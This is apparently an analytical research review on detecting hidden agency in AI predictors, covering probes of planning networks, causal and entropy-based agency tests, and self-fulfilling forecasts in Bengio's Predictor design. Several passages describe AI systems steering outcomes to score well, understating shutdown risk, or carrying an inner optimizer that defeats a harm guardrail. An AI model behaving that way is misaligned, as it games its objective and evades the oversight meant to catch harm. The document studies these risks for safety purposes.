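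The editing experiments are more informative because they rule out the possibility that the network chooses its moves by reflex and separately forecasts them. A probe would find an accurate "plan" in such a network, even though the plan had no influence on the game. Bush and colleagues' edits show that the represented route helps cause the moves, but not why the network selected that route. If an engineer connected a network that infers routes to the game's controls, editing its forecast would also change how the boxes move.

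Values would help to answer that only if it is clear whose values they are. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues proposed a network that models other agents from their behaviour alone. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) describes an observer that predicts an actor's goal or preference, its next action and the states it will visit. Giving more weight to routes that end on targets would likewise help an observer predict Sokoban players, because competent players push boxes there. The observer might also resist an edit that would trap a box, since a competent player would be unlikely to make that push.

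The values in the Sokoban case are probably the network's own, because it had no other player to model and its reward came from the results of its own moves. This argument relies more on the training history than on the activations, and it would be harder to make for a large predictor trained on records of human behaviour, which reflect many people's goals. Training twin networks, one to infer routes and one to choose them, would allow a more direct comparison.

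Pacing is the one item that a route-inferring network could not reproduce. Such a network might predict that another player will pace, but it cannot give up points in the game for more time to compute. The evidence shows that training rewarded pacing, but it doesn't show that the network chooses to pace by searching over outcomes. A probe for whether the network was in a cycle had an F1 score of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, so pacing may be closer to a learned reflex that operates while the plan is incomplete.

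### Maps and plans in a language model

Language-model agents are a harder case because their training includes a lot of prediction. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that received a maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The researchers tried to decode both a map of the maze and the model's next ten moves.

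The map probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was much worse at locating walls. These findings concern beliefs, even the finding about the goal, because a model can represent where the goal square is without any tendency to go there. A model forecasting someone else's path through the maze would need the same map.

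The researchers also compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on the decoded map. This suggests that many errors came from false beliefs rather than a lack of direction. But this result does not distinguish an agent from a good forecaster, whose predictions would also go wrong if its map were wrong.

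The decoded moves are closer to a plan. The best probe identified the next move 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a route through a grid often continues in the same direction.

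Unlike the Sokoban experiments, the study did not edit the decoded plan. The researchers instead transplanted activations from versions of the maze with the agent or the goal in a different place. Changing a single layer at the positions they had probed did not affect the model's choice of move. The choice changed only when they altered all layers at once, either where the model read the maze or just before it answered. But those edits changed what the model had read about the maze, and a forecaster's answer should also change if the goal moves.

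## A reward predictor that formal tests label an agent

The Sokoban network chose moves and also estimated its future reward. In actor-critic learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts reward. The critic is a useful case for agency detectors because it only makes predictions but still meets one formal definition of agency.

### The actor and the critic

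Suppose the repair crew can replace either valve, and earns a reward R of 1 if the wall then dries and 0 if it stays damp. The critic outputs a list, Q, of the expected reward for each action. After the inspector finds the damp patch, an accurate critic lists 0.8 for replacing valve A and 0.2 for replacing valve B. The actor follows this advice and replaces valve A, so the critic's forecast for the chosen action, Y, is 0.8. The repair changes the state of the wall, S, which determines R. The critic then receives the score

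W = −(R − Y)²

With a forecast of 0.8, W is −0.04 if the wall dries and −0.64 if it doesn't, an average of −0.16. A forecast of 0.91 would give an average of about −0.172, so the critic does best by reporting the true probability. W is a score variable, which means it records how accurate a prediction was, not a state of the world that someone might want. A critic that correctly forecasts a reward of 0 gets the best possible score, even though the wall is still damp.

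### Mechanisms and terminal edges

Kenton and colleagues turned their definition of an agent, a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects, into a series of experiments. They illustrate these with a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

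0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it goes left, the chance is 0.30. These numbers swap if an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and a mouse that learns about the change will start going left.

The method pairs every variable with a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that determines it. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism of its choice is its decision rule. An experimenter who changes a mechanism leaves the change in place for many rounds so the mouse can adapt. To test whether one mechanism affects another, the experimenter varies the first, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the second changes. If it does, the method draws an edge between them.

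The mouse's rule responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, but the mouse's position matters only as a way to reach the cheese. The experimenter can detect this by changing a variable's mechanism so that the variable ignores its inputs. If getting the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice.

The method calls an edge from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D terminal if it passes two checks:

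1. D's rule still responds to X's mechanism after the experimenter has cut X's effects on the variables that directly depend on it.
2. D's rule stops responding once the experimenter has cut D's own effects in the same way.

The first check picks out things that matter for their own sake, and the second picks out rules that adapt because of their effects. According to a summary by DeepMind (2022), where most of the researchers worked, an incoming terminal edge marks a decision and an outgoing one marks a utility. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent.

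### Why the critic counts as an agent

The same checks apply to the critic. If the pipes change so that replacing valve A dries the wall only 30% of the time, the critic outputs 0.3 after more training, so its rule responds to the mechanism of S. But if the reward no longer depended on the wall, the rule would not respond to the pipe change, so the edge from the mechanism of S to the critic's rule is not terminal.

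By contrast, if the score W compared Y with twice the reward, the critic would learn to report 1.6 instead of 0.8. The edge passes the first check because nothing depends on W, so there are no effects to cut. It also passes the second, because if Y ignored Q, the critic's output could not affect the score and the critic would not adapt to it. The method therefore labels Q a decision and W its utility.

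The actor is a separate agent whose utility is Y, because it picks the action with the highest forecast. As long as the critic's rule stays fixed, the actor does not respond to changes in how the wall behaves.

Kenton and colleagues consider this result correct, and by their definition it is. It is a false positive only if the test is meant to detect whether the critic steers the world. In the diagram, no path runs from the critic's output through the wall or the reward to W, so the critic can improve its score only by changing its forecast. A forecast that affected the outcome it predicts would need a different diagram. Over many rounds the critic does influence the actor, but the method holds the actor's rule fixed when it is applied to the critic.

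The paper proves that the method makes no mistakes under five assumptions, but the proof cannot settle whether a critic should be called an agent. The proof takes a system's decisions and utilities as given and shows that the experiments recover them. One of the assumptions is that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges, so a critic that adapts to its score must already count as a decision for the proof to apply.

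The paper includes a negative control, a chain in which X affects Y and Y affects Z, and the method correctly finds no agent there. This is an easy control because no mechanism in the chain adapts to anything. A harder one would include a mechanism that, like the critic, learns from feedback without steering.

As with the thermostat, the agent label also depends on counting the process that created the system, which here is the critic's training. A critic with frozen weights would keep outputting 0.8 after the pipes had changed. Freezing the weights removes the false alarm, but the test would then also miss a steering program whose rule can no longer change.

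### One agent or two

Kenton and colleagues chose this example because a diagram that seems reasonable leads to the wrong conclusion about the whole system. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had pointed out to them that someone might model the critic as the only agent and treat the actor as part of the environment.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced the concept that makes this a problem, the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable if it can influence its utility through that variable. According to *Incentives from a Causal Perspective*, the variable must lie on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility, and it can be the utility itself. In the critic-only diagram, neither the wall nor the reward lies on such a path. An analyst would therefore conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either, although training pushes the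 actor and critic, taken together, towards actions that bring reward.

A coarser diagram that includes only the action, the wall and the reward gives the right answer. If replacing valve A starts to fail 90% of the time, the critic lowers its forecast for that action to 0.1, and the actor switches to valve B, whose forecast is still 0.2. The actor does not respond in the detailed diagram because the experimenter holds the critic fixed. The coarser diagram has no critic to hold fixed, so the rule for choosing actions responds to how the wall behaves.

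It also responds to what earns a reward, and that edge is terminal, so the action is a decision and the reward is its utility. The system has an instrumental control incentive on both the wall and the reward, because the wall lies on the path from the action to the reward and the reward lies at the end.

The critic-only diagram misrepresents the system, though it arguably describes the critic correctly, which has no incentive to influence the wall. Similarly, a laboratory that tested a Predictor alone would miss the incentive that appears once someone connects it to a program that acts on its forecasts.

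There is some disagreement about which diagram is best. In a critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov modelled a standard actor-critic algorithm as a single agent, with the critic as part of the actor's mechanism. Leventov also objected that the method assumes mechanisms stay fixed within a round, whereas an agent capable of reflection can change its policy after a single event.

On the forum where Kenton and colleagues presented the work, Ryan Carey argued that the definition works well once the variables are divided into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but that physical systems do not come divided this way. He asked, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a coauthor of the paper, replied that evolution would have produced a different reflex in a different world, so the reflex results from a decision by evolution. By the same reasoning, the critic's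 agency comes from its training.

Kenton has no results on this but expects that a coarser choice of variables will usually preserve whether a system contains any agent, though not how many. Everitt said that the method cannot yet list all the agents in an environment and that its main value is to clarify concepts. One obstacle is the amount of computation needed. To confirm that there is no edge between two variables, the algorithm as written has to try every combination of values for the other variables. With 40 two-state variables, that is 2^38 combinations for each pair, or about 275 billion.

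### When the diagram leaves out the score

An investigator studying an unfamiliar network may not know that W exists. Kenton and colleagues warn that if a diagram omits a utility but includes the variables it directly depends on, the method will label those variables as utilities instead. For the critic, those variables are R and Y.

Suppose the owner starts awarding 2 points for a dry wall instead of 1. The critic learns to forecast 1.6 for replacing valve A, so its rule responds to the mechanism of R. If W is in the diagram, the experimenter can make W ignore its inputs, and the critic then stops responding. The edge fails the first check, so R is not a utility. If W is missing, R has no effects in the diagram to cut. The critic still responds, and it stops only when Y ignores Q, so the edge passes both checks. The method therefore labels the reward as something the critic values for its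 own sake.

The forecast Y becomes a utility of the critic for the same reason. It was already the actor's utility, so terminal edges now connect the actor, the critic, the forecast and the reward, and the method merges them into one agent. This describes the whole system fairly but is a false positive for the critic. An investigator who reads the labels literally would conclude that the critic wants rewards to be high, although a critic trained on W gains nothing from a higher reward if it predicts that reward equally well.

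This error depends on the diagram having separate variables for the critic's output, Q, and the forecast for the chosen action, Y, which lets the experimenter cut the link between them. A simpler diagram for a Predictor might have one variable for its answer and one for the outcome. Without the score, the answer would have no effects to cut, so the edge from the outcome's mechanism would fail the second check and the method would find no agent. If the investigator added a variable for the printed copy of the answer, the method would find an agent that values the outcome.

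Kenton and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a thermometer. A blueprint determines how a manufacturer builds the thermometer, which determines whether its readings are correct. When a model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and correctness as variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision that optimizes correctness, and if the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues consider each label reasonable in its context, since someone designed the thermometer to be accurate. But a safety investigator who finds a measuring instrument labelled a "decision" still has to ask what the decision is for.

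### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The causal method gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a continuous score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random:

MEG = max over p of E[Σ_D (ln p(D | inputs) − ln(1/n_D))]

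The sum runs over the system's decisions D, n_D is the number of options for each, and E averages over what the system actually does. The maximum is over a set of policies p that an agent with the supposed goal might follow. For each possible level of success, the set contains the most random policy that achieves it. This allows for clumsy agents as well as perfect ones, without assuming anything else about them.

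For a single decision, these policies have the form

p(d) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d)

This is the formula from planning as inference, with β as an inverse temperature, so β = 0 gives a random choice.

MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of a mouse that sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives weights of 2 and 0.5 and therefore a probability of 2/2.5 = 0.8. The score is

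MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

A program that names which of two valves is leaking can get the same score as the mouse. If inspections favour valves A and B equally often, always by four to one, and the program samples its answer from the posterior, it names the favoured valve with probability 0.8. When the supposed goal is to name the favoured valve, the calculation is the same as for the mouse, and the program scores 0.19. It also scores 0.19 when the supposed goal is to name the valve that is actually leaking, because a larger β makes up for the smaller difference in expected utility.

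A program that always names the favoured valve scores 0.69, so ordinary best-guess diagnosis counts as maximally goal-directed. The sampler's score also rises with the strength of the evidence. Two independent damp patches make the odds 16 to 1 and raise its score from 0.19 to 0.47, although its method has not changed.

These are false positives only if the investigator treats any high score as an alarm, because MEG always measures goal-directedness towards something specific. MacDermott and colleagues prove (Proposition 3.3) that a system scores 0 towards anything its decisions cannot affect. No report can change which valve leaks, so every program scores 0 towards making valve A leak. If nobody reads the reports, every program also scores 0 towards getting a valve replaced.

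If the crew replaces whichever valve the report names, the choice of target can distinguish inference from steering. The table compares both inference programs with a steering program that always names valve A to get it replaced.

| Program | Matching the answer the evidence favours | Getting valve A replaced | Making valve A the leaking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the posterior | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
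| Always names the favoured valve | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Always names valve A | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

The zeros in the middle column depend on testing the programs on varied evidence. If every inspection favoured valve A, the sampler would score 0.19 towards getting valve A replaced, and the best-guess program would score 0.69, the same as the steering program.

MEG also avoids the error that the causal method makes when W is missing, provided the investigator tests the reward alone. In the diagram, the critic's output does not affect the reward, so the critic scores 0 towards it whether or not the diagram includes W. Another theorem in the paper implies that the critic scores at least as high towards R and Y together as towards W, because W depends on the critic's output only through them. An investigator who tested the pair might wrongly attribute the result to the reward.

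MacDermott and colleagues list several advantages over the causal method, including that MEG needs no mechanism variables. They point out that the same mouse can be drawn with or without these variables, but the causal method finds an agent only when they are included. MEG gives both versions the same score. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, which removes one difficulty with reading a planner's temperature.

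Choosing a threshold for an alarm is still hard because the maximum score grows with the size of the problem. For a diagnosis of 40 valves, each either leaking or sound, the maximum is 40 × ln 2, about 27.7, so a harmless program that diagnoses a large plant could far outscore the mouse. The score also doesn't depend on direction, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets 0.69 too.

The choice of variables matters even more. With a sufficiently flexible set of utilities, every deterministic system gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful. The same applies to a Predictor and its answers. A system may also score misleadingly low if it pursues something the investigator did not think to measure.

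*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this dependence as a strength because the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Rajcic and Søgaard take the same dependence as evidence that the property is not objective.

The 2024 paper's experiments used a grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. MEG scores fell towards 0 as the policies became more random. For optimal policies, the score for the known reward was 37.8 when the goal covered one square and between 16.8 and 21.4 when it covered two to four, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. None of the tested systems did inference, so the experiments do not show how MEG would score a good predictor in practice.

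### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent description gives a function that the system optimizes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent, if both kinds are equally likely beforehand:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

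M_agent is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over the candidate goals, and M_device is the same average over the device descriptions. The result depends on which descriptions the observer considers and how much weight each gets.

Orseau and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world with four balloons as the possible goals. The devices were simple reactive rules that chose the next move from the last move and what was directly ahead. When the system went straight to one balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles, the odds overwhelmingly favoured a device.

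Their formulas also apply to the valve programs. Suppose the only candidate goal is to name the valve that the evidence favours, with an unknown error rate. If a program does so in k out of T inspections, the agent description gives its answers a probability of

M_agent = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k inspections out of T. The device is a table that lists a separate, unknown tendency for each kind of evidence. If a kind of evidence led to one answer a times and the other b times, it contributes a factor of

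a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

If ten inspections favour each valve five times and a program always names the favoured one, M_agent is 1/11 and M_device is (1/6)² = 1/36, so the probability of an agent is 36/47, about 0.77. For a sampler that names the favoured valve in four of the five cases of each kind, the probability is about 0.65. Both programs do benign inference, but the test classifies both as probable agents.

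After a single inspection, M_agent and M_device are both 1/2, so the probability stays at 0.5. Kenton and colleagues criticize the approach for this, because a system with very few possible behaviours gives an observer nothing to compress. They also object that the test considers only what a system actually does, so it could count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

The error gets worse as the inference becomes more varied. If each of the ten inspections produced a new kind of evidence, the table would need ten entries, M_device would fall to 1/1,024, and the probability that the best-guess program is an agent would be 0.99. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without tree search. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of weights, while the agent description, "it wants to win", is much shorter.

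However, a table is a poor description of an inference program. An observer could add a short device that applies Bayes' rule and reports the answer. That device would be about as simple to describe as the goal of being accurate, so the verdict between device and agent would be close to even. Orseau and colleagues call a thermostat a borderline case for the same reason.

In the most general version of the test, the devices include every computable program, each weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Some of these programs interpret a goal and act on it, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of such an interpreter to the description. If the interpreter were 20 bits long, the odds in favour of an agent could not exceed about a million to one, however long the observer watched.

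That version is not computable. A more practical one, the speed prior, also penalizes devices for the time they take to run, which greatly weakens the limit. It does not penalize agent descriptions for the time planning takes, so Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may start to look like an agent, and they suggest a heavier penalty on goals. Systems that solve hard inference problems would be especially likely to be mislabeled. A device that compares 2^40 combinations of leaks would receive a large penalty for its running time, whereas the goal "find the most probable combination" is short.

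An inference program described by the function it optimizes would therefore usually count as an agent, with accuracy as its goal. The definition allows this because a utility can depend on the whole history of inputs and outputs, including the program's answers. The test has no counterpart to Proposition 3.3, so the result does not depend on whether those answers affect anything.

The list of candidate goals can change this verdict. In the grid world, a system that followed the walls looked like a device, partly because "avoid walls" was not among the four goals. If the valve observer considers only the goals of getting valve A or valve B replaced, the probability that the best-guess program is an agent falls from 0.77 to about 0.01. The probability is still 0.77 for the steering program that always names valve A.

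A list of outcomes therefore detects hidden agency better than a list that includes accuracy, but an investigator does not know which outcomes to include. Accurate answers also bring about some of these outcomes. If the crew acts on the reports and the list includes "the valve that the evidence favours gets replaced", the best-guess program fits that goal perfectly and again looks like an agent.

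## Predictors that model agents or change what they predict

The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would have to forecast the behavior of people and machines that have goals, as well as things like a leaking valve that have no goals and don't react to forecasts. Some of its forecasts would also change what happens next. Either situation could set off an agency detector. When forecasts affect outcomes, a system can also have an incentive to steer those outcomes, even if its developers score it only on accuracy.

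### Goals that belong to someone else

Suppose a Predictor has to forecast which valve a contractor will name as the leaking one. The contractor may be honest, or may want valve A replaced whatever the evidence. When the evidence favours B, an honest contractor still names A 20% of the time, while one who wants A replaced always does. The Predictor starts with even odds and twice sees the contractor name A against the evidence:

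P(wants A replaced) = (0.5 × 1²) / (0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.96

The next time the evidence favours B, it forecasts that the contractor will name A with probability 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.2, or about 0.97.

A probe of this Predictor could find the goal "get valve A replaced" with a strength of 0.96. Setting the goal to zero would lower the forecast from 0.97 to 0.20, so the goal would also affect the output. But the inference is still benign, because the goal is a hypothesis about the contractor that explains the contractor's past reports. An investigator might also find a plan and a search that are used only to make the forecast, as in a network that infers another player's route in Sokoban.

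Ordinary language models also represent other people's goals. For *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote pairs of messages that ended in the same words, such as the announcement of a finished birdhouse. Only the opening showed whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism. A linear probe on the model's state just before its reply distinguished the two goals perfectly in all six models tested, including for phrasings the probe had not been trained on. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. In two models also tested before instruction tuning, the probe's accuracy was already 99%. When the sender only hinted at the goal, such as by mentioning that the object was a birthday present, the probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time.

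A detector that raised an alarm whenever it found a goal represented in a model would flag all six models, because they represent what their users want. Yet three of the models respected a user's wish for recognition in only 57% to 65% of their replies, and gave unrequested feedback in the rest. When Kwon strengthened a signal closely tied to the represented goal, the rate rose to between 85% and 98%. The edit shows that the represented goal can drive a model's behaviour, although it is still the user's goal.

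*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes a similar confusion in research on evaluation awareness. Researchers had shown models transcripts, asked whether they came from an evaluation, and concluded that the models can tell when they are being evaluated. The paper argues that classifying transcripts is a third-person skill and does not establish a first-person awareness of being evaluated. Recognizing that a contractor wants valve A replaced is likewise different from wanting it replaced.

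### When a model imitates its subject

The difference is harder to maintain for a language model that continues text. If the model predicts the contractor's next report and someone forwards the prediction to the crew, the prediction has the same effect as the report. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that chat models have no strong distinction between acting and speaking. An investigator therefore can't easily catch one acting against its stated beliefs, which would be the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent.

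Training seems to affect how far imitation changes a model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) measured models' internal representations of truth while they adopted personas. These representations stayed largely the same even when the models' answers fitted the persona, but deeper character training began to shift the representations, most clearly in the larger model. These results concern beliefs, and goals may behave differently.

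There is some evidence that representations of a character's states can affect a model's own work. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). Anthropic suggests that strengthening the representation of calm could make the model less likely to write hacky code.

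LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* treats imitation as one source of hidden agency. Human writing expresses goals, so a model that learns to reproduce it also learns to write as if it had goals, and reinforcement learning may then strengthen this tendency. Scientist AI's designers try to prevent this by changing the training data. If someone writes "My goal is to destroy the world", the dataset records who wrote those words and when. The Predictor then has to explain why the person wrote the sentence, rather than continue it in the person's voice.

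Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor could still be used to imitate the contractor. It could supply the probability of each possible next word, and an engineer could run it in a loop that writes what the contractor would write. The combined system might then act like the contractor, though the loop would be ordinary code that anyone could inspect. They also consider the case where a malicious agent is the best explanation of the data. The exact posterior would then contain a model of that agent without being an agent itself, and its estimates of harm would rise. This is less reassuring in practice because a trained network only approximates the posterior.

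### Forecasts that make themselves true

LawZero illustrates how a predictor can change what it predicts with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to forecast the result. The player can be right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a system that predicts share prices. If people trade on each prediction before the system learns the price that determines its score, it has the incentive and the ability to move the price. The incentive disappears if the prices used in training are independent of its answers.

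Bengio and colleagues reduce the problem to a random walk, which moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of a step up equals the forecast p, clamped to stay between 1/4 and 3/4:

P(up | forecast p) = min(max(p, 1/4), 3/4)

Any forecast in that range makes itself true. To simulate the walk, a program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and step up if the number is below the clamped forecast. If it stepped up when the number was above the clamped forecast instead, the chance of a step up would be one minus that forecast, and only a forecast of 1/2 would make itself true.

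Now suppose developers score the system by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened.

| Forecast of a step up | Actual chance | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The first three forecasts are all correct, but 0.75 scores best because it makes the walk more predictable. A forecast of 0.25 does equally well. If a laboratory tested two systems for 100 steps each and kept the one with the lower loss, a system that always forecast 3/4 would beat one that always forecast 1/2 more than 99% of the time. Its walk would also end about 50 steps above the start on average, even though the laboratory selected only for low loss. The critic's score variable gave it no incentive to steer because its forecasts could not affect the reward. Here the forecast affects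 the outcome, so scoring a system on accuracy gives it an incentive to steer.

The best-scoring forecast may not be honest. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) distinguishes forecasts that maximize the expected score from those that match the forecaster's beliefs once the forecast is public. In the walk, 3/4 does both. Suppose instead that the chance of a plant shutdown is 0.2 plus half the announced probability. If the forecaster announces 0.4, the true chance is also 0.4, and the expected loss is 0.67. Announcing 0.18 makes the true chance 0.29 but lowers the expected loss to 0.64, because shutdowns become rarer and easier to predict. Selection on this score would favour a system that understates the risk.

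*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one, an extreme example of the same incentive. It also explains how steering could arise even if developers never deliberately train a system on the effects of its forecasts. A model trained on historical data might generalize badly once it learns it can influence events, or developers might use a training method that isn't based on gradients.

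Ordinary gradient training that ignores the forecast's effect on outcomes would not, on average, push the system away from any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4, because each one matches the outcomes it produces. Which of these forecasts the system gives could then depend on the starting weights, the order of the data or a hidden preference.

### Consequence-invariance

Consequence-invariance, the condition that training must ignore the effects of the Predictor's answers, is intended to keep such preferences out. In its informal version, the objective, the update rule and the choice between saved versions of the network must all ignore actual, predicted and desired effects. Keeping whichever system had the lower loss over 100 deployed forecasts would break this rule.

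The Predictor may still learn about its effects. If someone asks what will happen after a forecast of 3/4, it should answer that the chance of a step up is 3/4. Developers may also include observations made after deployment as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run.

The formal version is a symmetry. Bengio and colleagues consider every way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answer to a question before and after any such relabelling σ:

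Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Here y is the statement in question and x is what the question takes as given. The training objective must likewise give a Predictor and its relabelled version the same score, and each training step must treat them alike.

In the random walk, one relabelling swaps up with down at every future step and each forecast p with 1 − p. If the prior favours neither direction, this leaves every prior probability unchanged. An invariant Predictor asked only about the next step must therefore assign probability 1/2 to each direction. The average step is 2p − 1, which is zero at p = 1/2, so the symmetry rules out steering towards any self-fulfilling forecast with a nonzero average step. The symmetry still allows the Predictor to describe the effects of forecasts. The relabelling turns "a forecast of 3/4 makes a step up three times as likely as a step down" into "a forecast of 1/4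 makes a step down three times as likely as a step up", and both statements are true.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry, but a symmetric objective does not guarantee a symmetric result. Log loss on deployed forecasts gives 3/4 and 1/4 the same score, so it passes the swap test, but training on it could end at either forecast. The informal rule against signals from deployment excludes this objective. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between that rule and the formal symmetry to future work.

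They also acknowledge that the condition is only as neutral as the prior. If the prior already makes steps up more likely, the swap is not an allowed relabelling, and the condition permits a forecast above 1/2. They call the formal requirement strong and difficult to test or certify from behaviour alone. A forecast of 3/4 could come from a system that steers, or from an honest one with evidence of an upward trend.

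*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a behavioural check for this kind of steering. Researchers would tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask it which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A bias towards simple experiments could mean that the model is steering towards a more predictable world. But simple experiments may also be more common, so an honest forecaster could show the same bias.

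### Choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts

Even with an honest Predictor, something has to choose which forecast to publish. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the Scaffold, which is the code around the Predictor, does this. It searches for a forecast that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the effects of publishing it. If there are several, it selects one using written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm.

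Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, wants to remove even this choice, because a capable system could learn to exploit any discretion it has. In one example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Any of three answers, 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, would become correct if announced. Heitzig's oracle instead reports a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule.

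Under certain conditions, the set is an interval between the probability if the oracle gives no answer and the value the forecast reaches after repeated correction for its own effects. If the random walk has a 1/2 chance of stepping up without a forecast, the interval contains only 1/2. An alternative rule that includes every self-fulfilling forecast would give every value from 1/4 to 3/4, which is neutral but not very informative. The first rule depends heavily on its starting point, the probability without an answer. In the startup example, that probability is 0.4, and the resulting set includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9.

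Searching for a self-fulfilling forecast could easily cause a false alarm. With the reaction curve Heitzig uses, announcing 0.40 would lower the startup's chance of success to 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it to 0.23, and further corrections would bring the forecast toward 0.1. A program that makes these corrections proposes an answer, predicts its effects and revises it, much as a planner would. It would probably also count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because its answer would change if investors reacted differently. But it stops when the forecast agrees with the predicted outcome, whether or not the startup is likely to succeed.

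### The rarity argument

An inner optimizer could still arise in a network that developers never rewarded for steering. This is more plausible if the network predicts what planners will do, because a network that predicts them well may already contain planning machinery, and a fairly small change might lead it to apply that machinery to its own answers.

Bengio and colleagues reply that such networks are rare. In its summary of a talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes agentic predictors as occupying an "exponentially small volume in predictor space". (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it internally represents.) The 2026 theorem relies on the claim that, among networks with similar loss, very few make the particular pattern of errors that a harmful plan needs. A network counts as dangerous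 if using it, even behind the guardrail, raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen threshold compared with never answering.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical replies for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of networks at a given loss make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They call the numbers illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

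An inner optimizer would make the errors dependent, though, because a single mechanism that lowers every estimate of harm could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one network in a million had such a mechanism, at least one in a million would be dangerous, however many errors the plan required. A more detailed version of the bound corrects for starting distributions that favour dangerous networks, but a correction this large would cancel nearly all of the rarity of dangerous networks.

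The reply therefore rests on several assumptions:

- The harm requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones. A disaster that could follow from one slightly wrong answer is outside the argument.
- Networks that make these errors do not occupy a large share of the networks with similar loss. They could if the errors hardly affected the loss, because the weights could then vary widely without penalty.
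- The starting distribution does not favour dangerous networks. The design avoids starting from a pretrained language model, which may already have learned to imitate people with goals.
- Training does not greatly increase the dangerous share. Consequence-invariance removes any direct reason for it to do so, but gradients and other information available to the optimizer could still happen to favour dangerous networks.
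- The exact posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail, and nobody has engineered the prior or the data to cause harm.

The second and fourth assumptions seem the most doubtful, because both depend on how real networks represent their answers, and we can learn little about that by counting possible errors. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the fourth by checking whether gradients and similar features predict stand-ins for dangerous behaviour among networks with matched loss.

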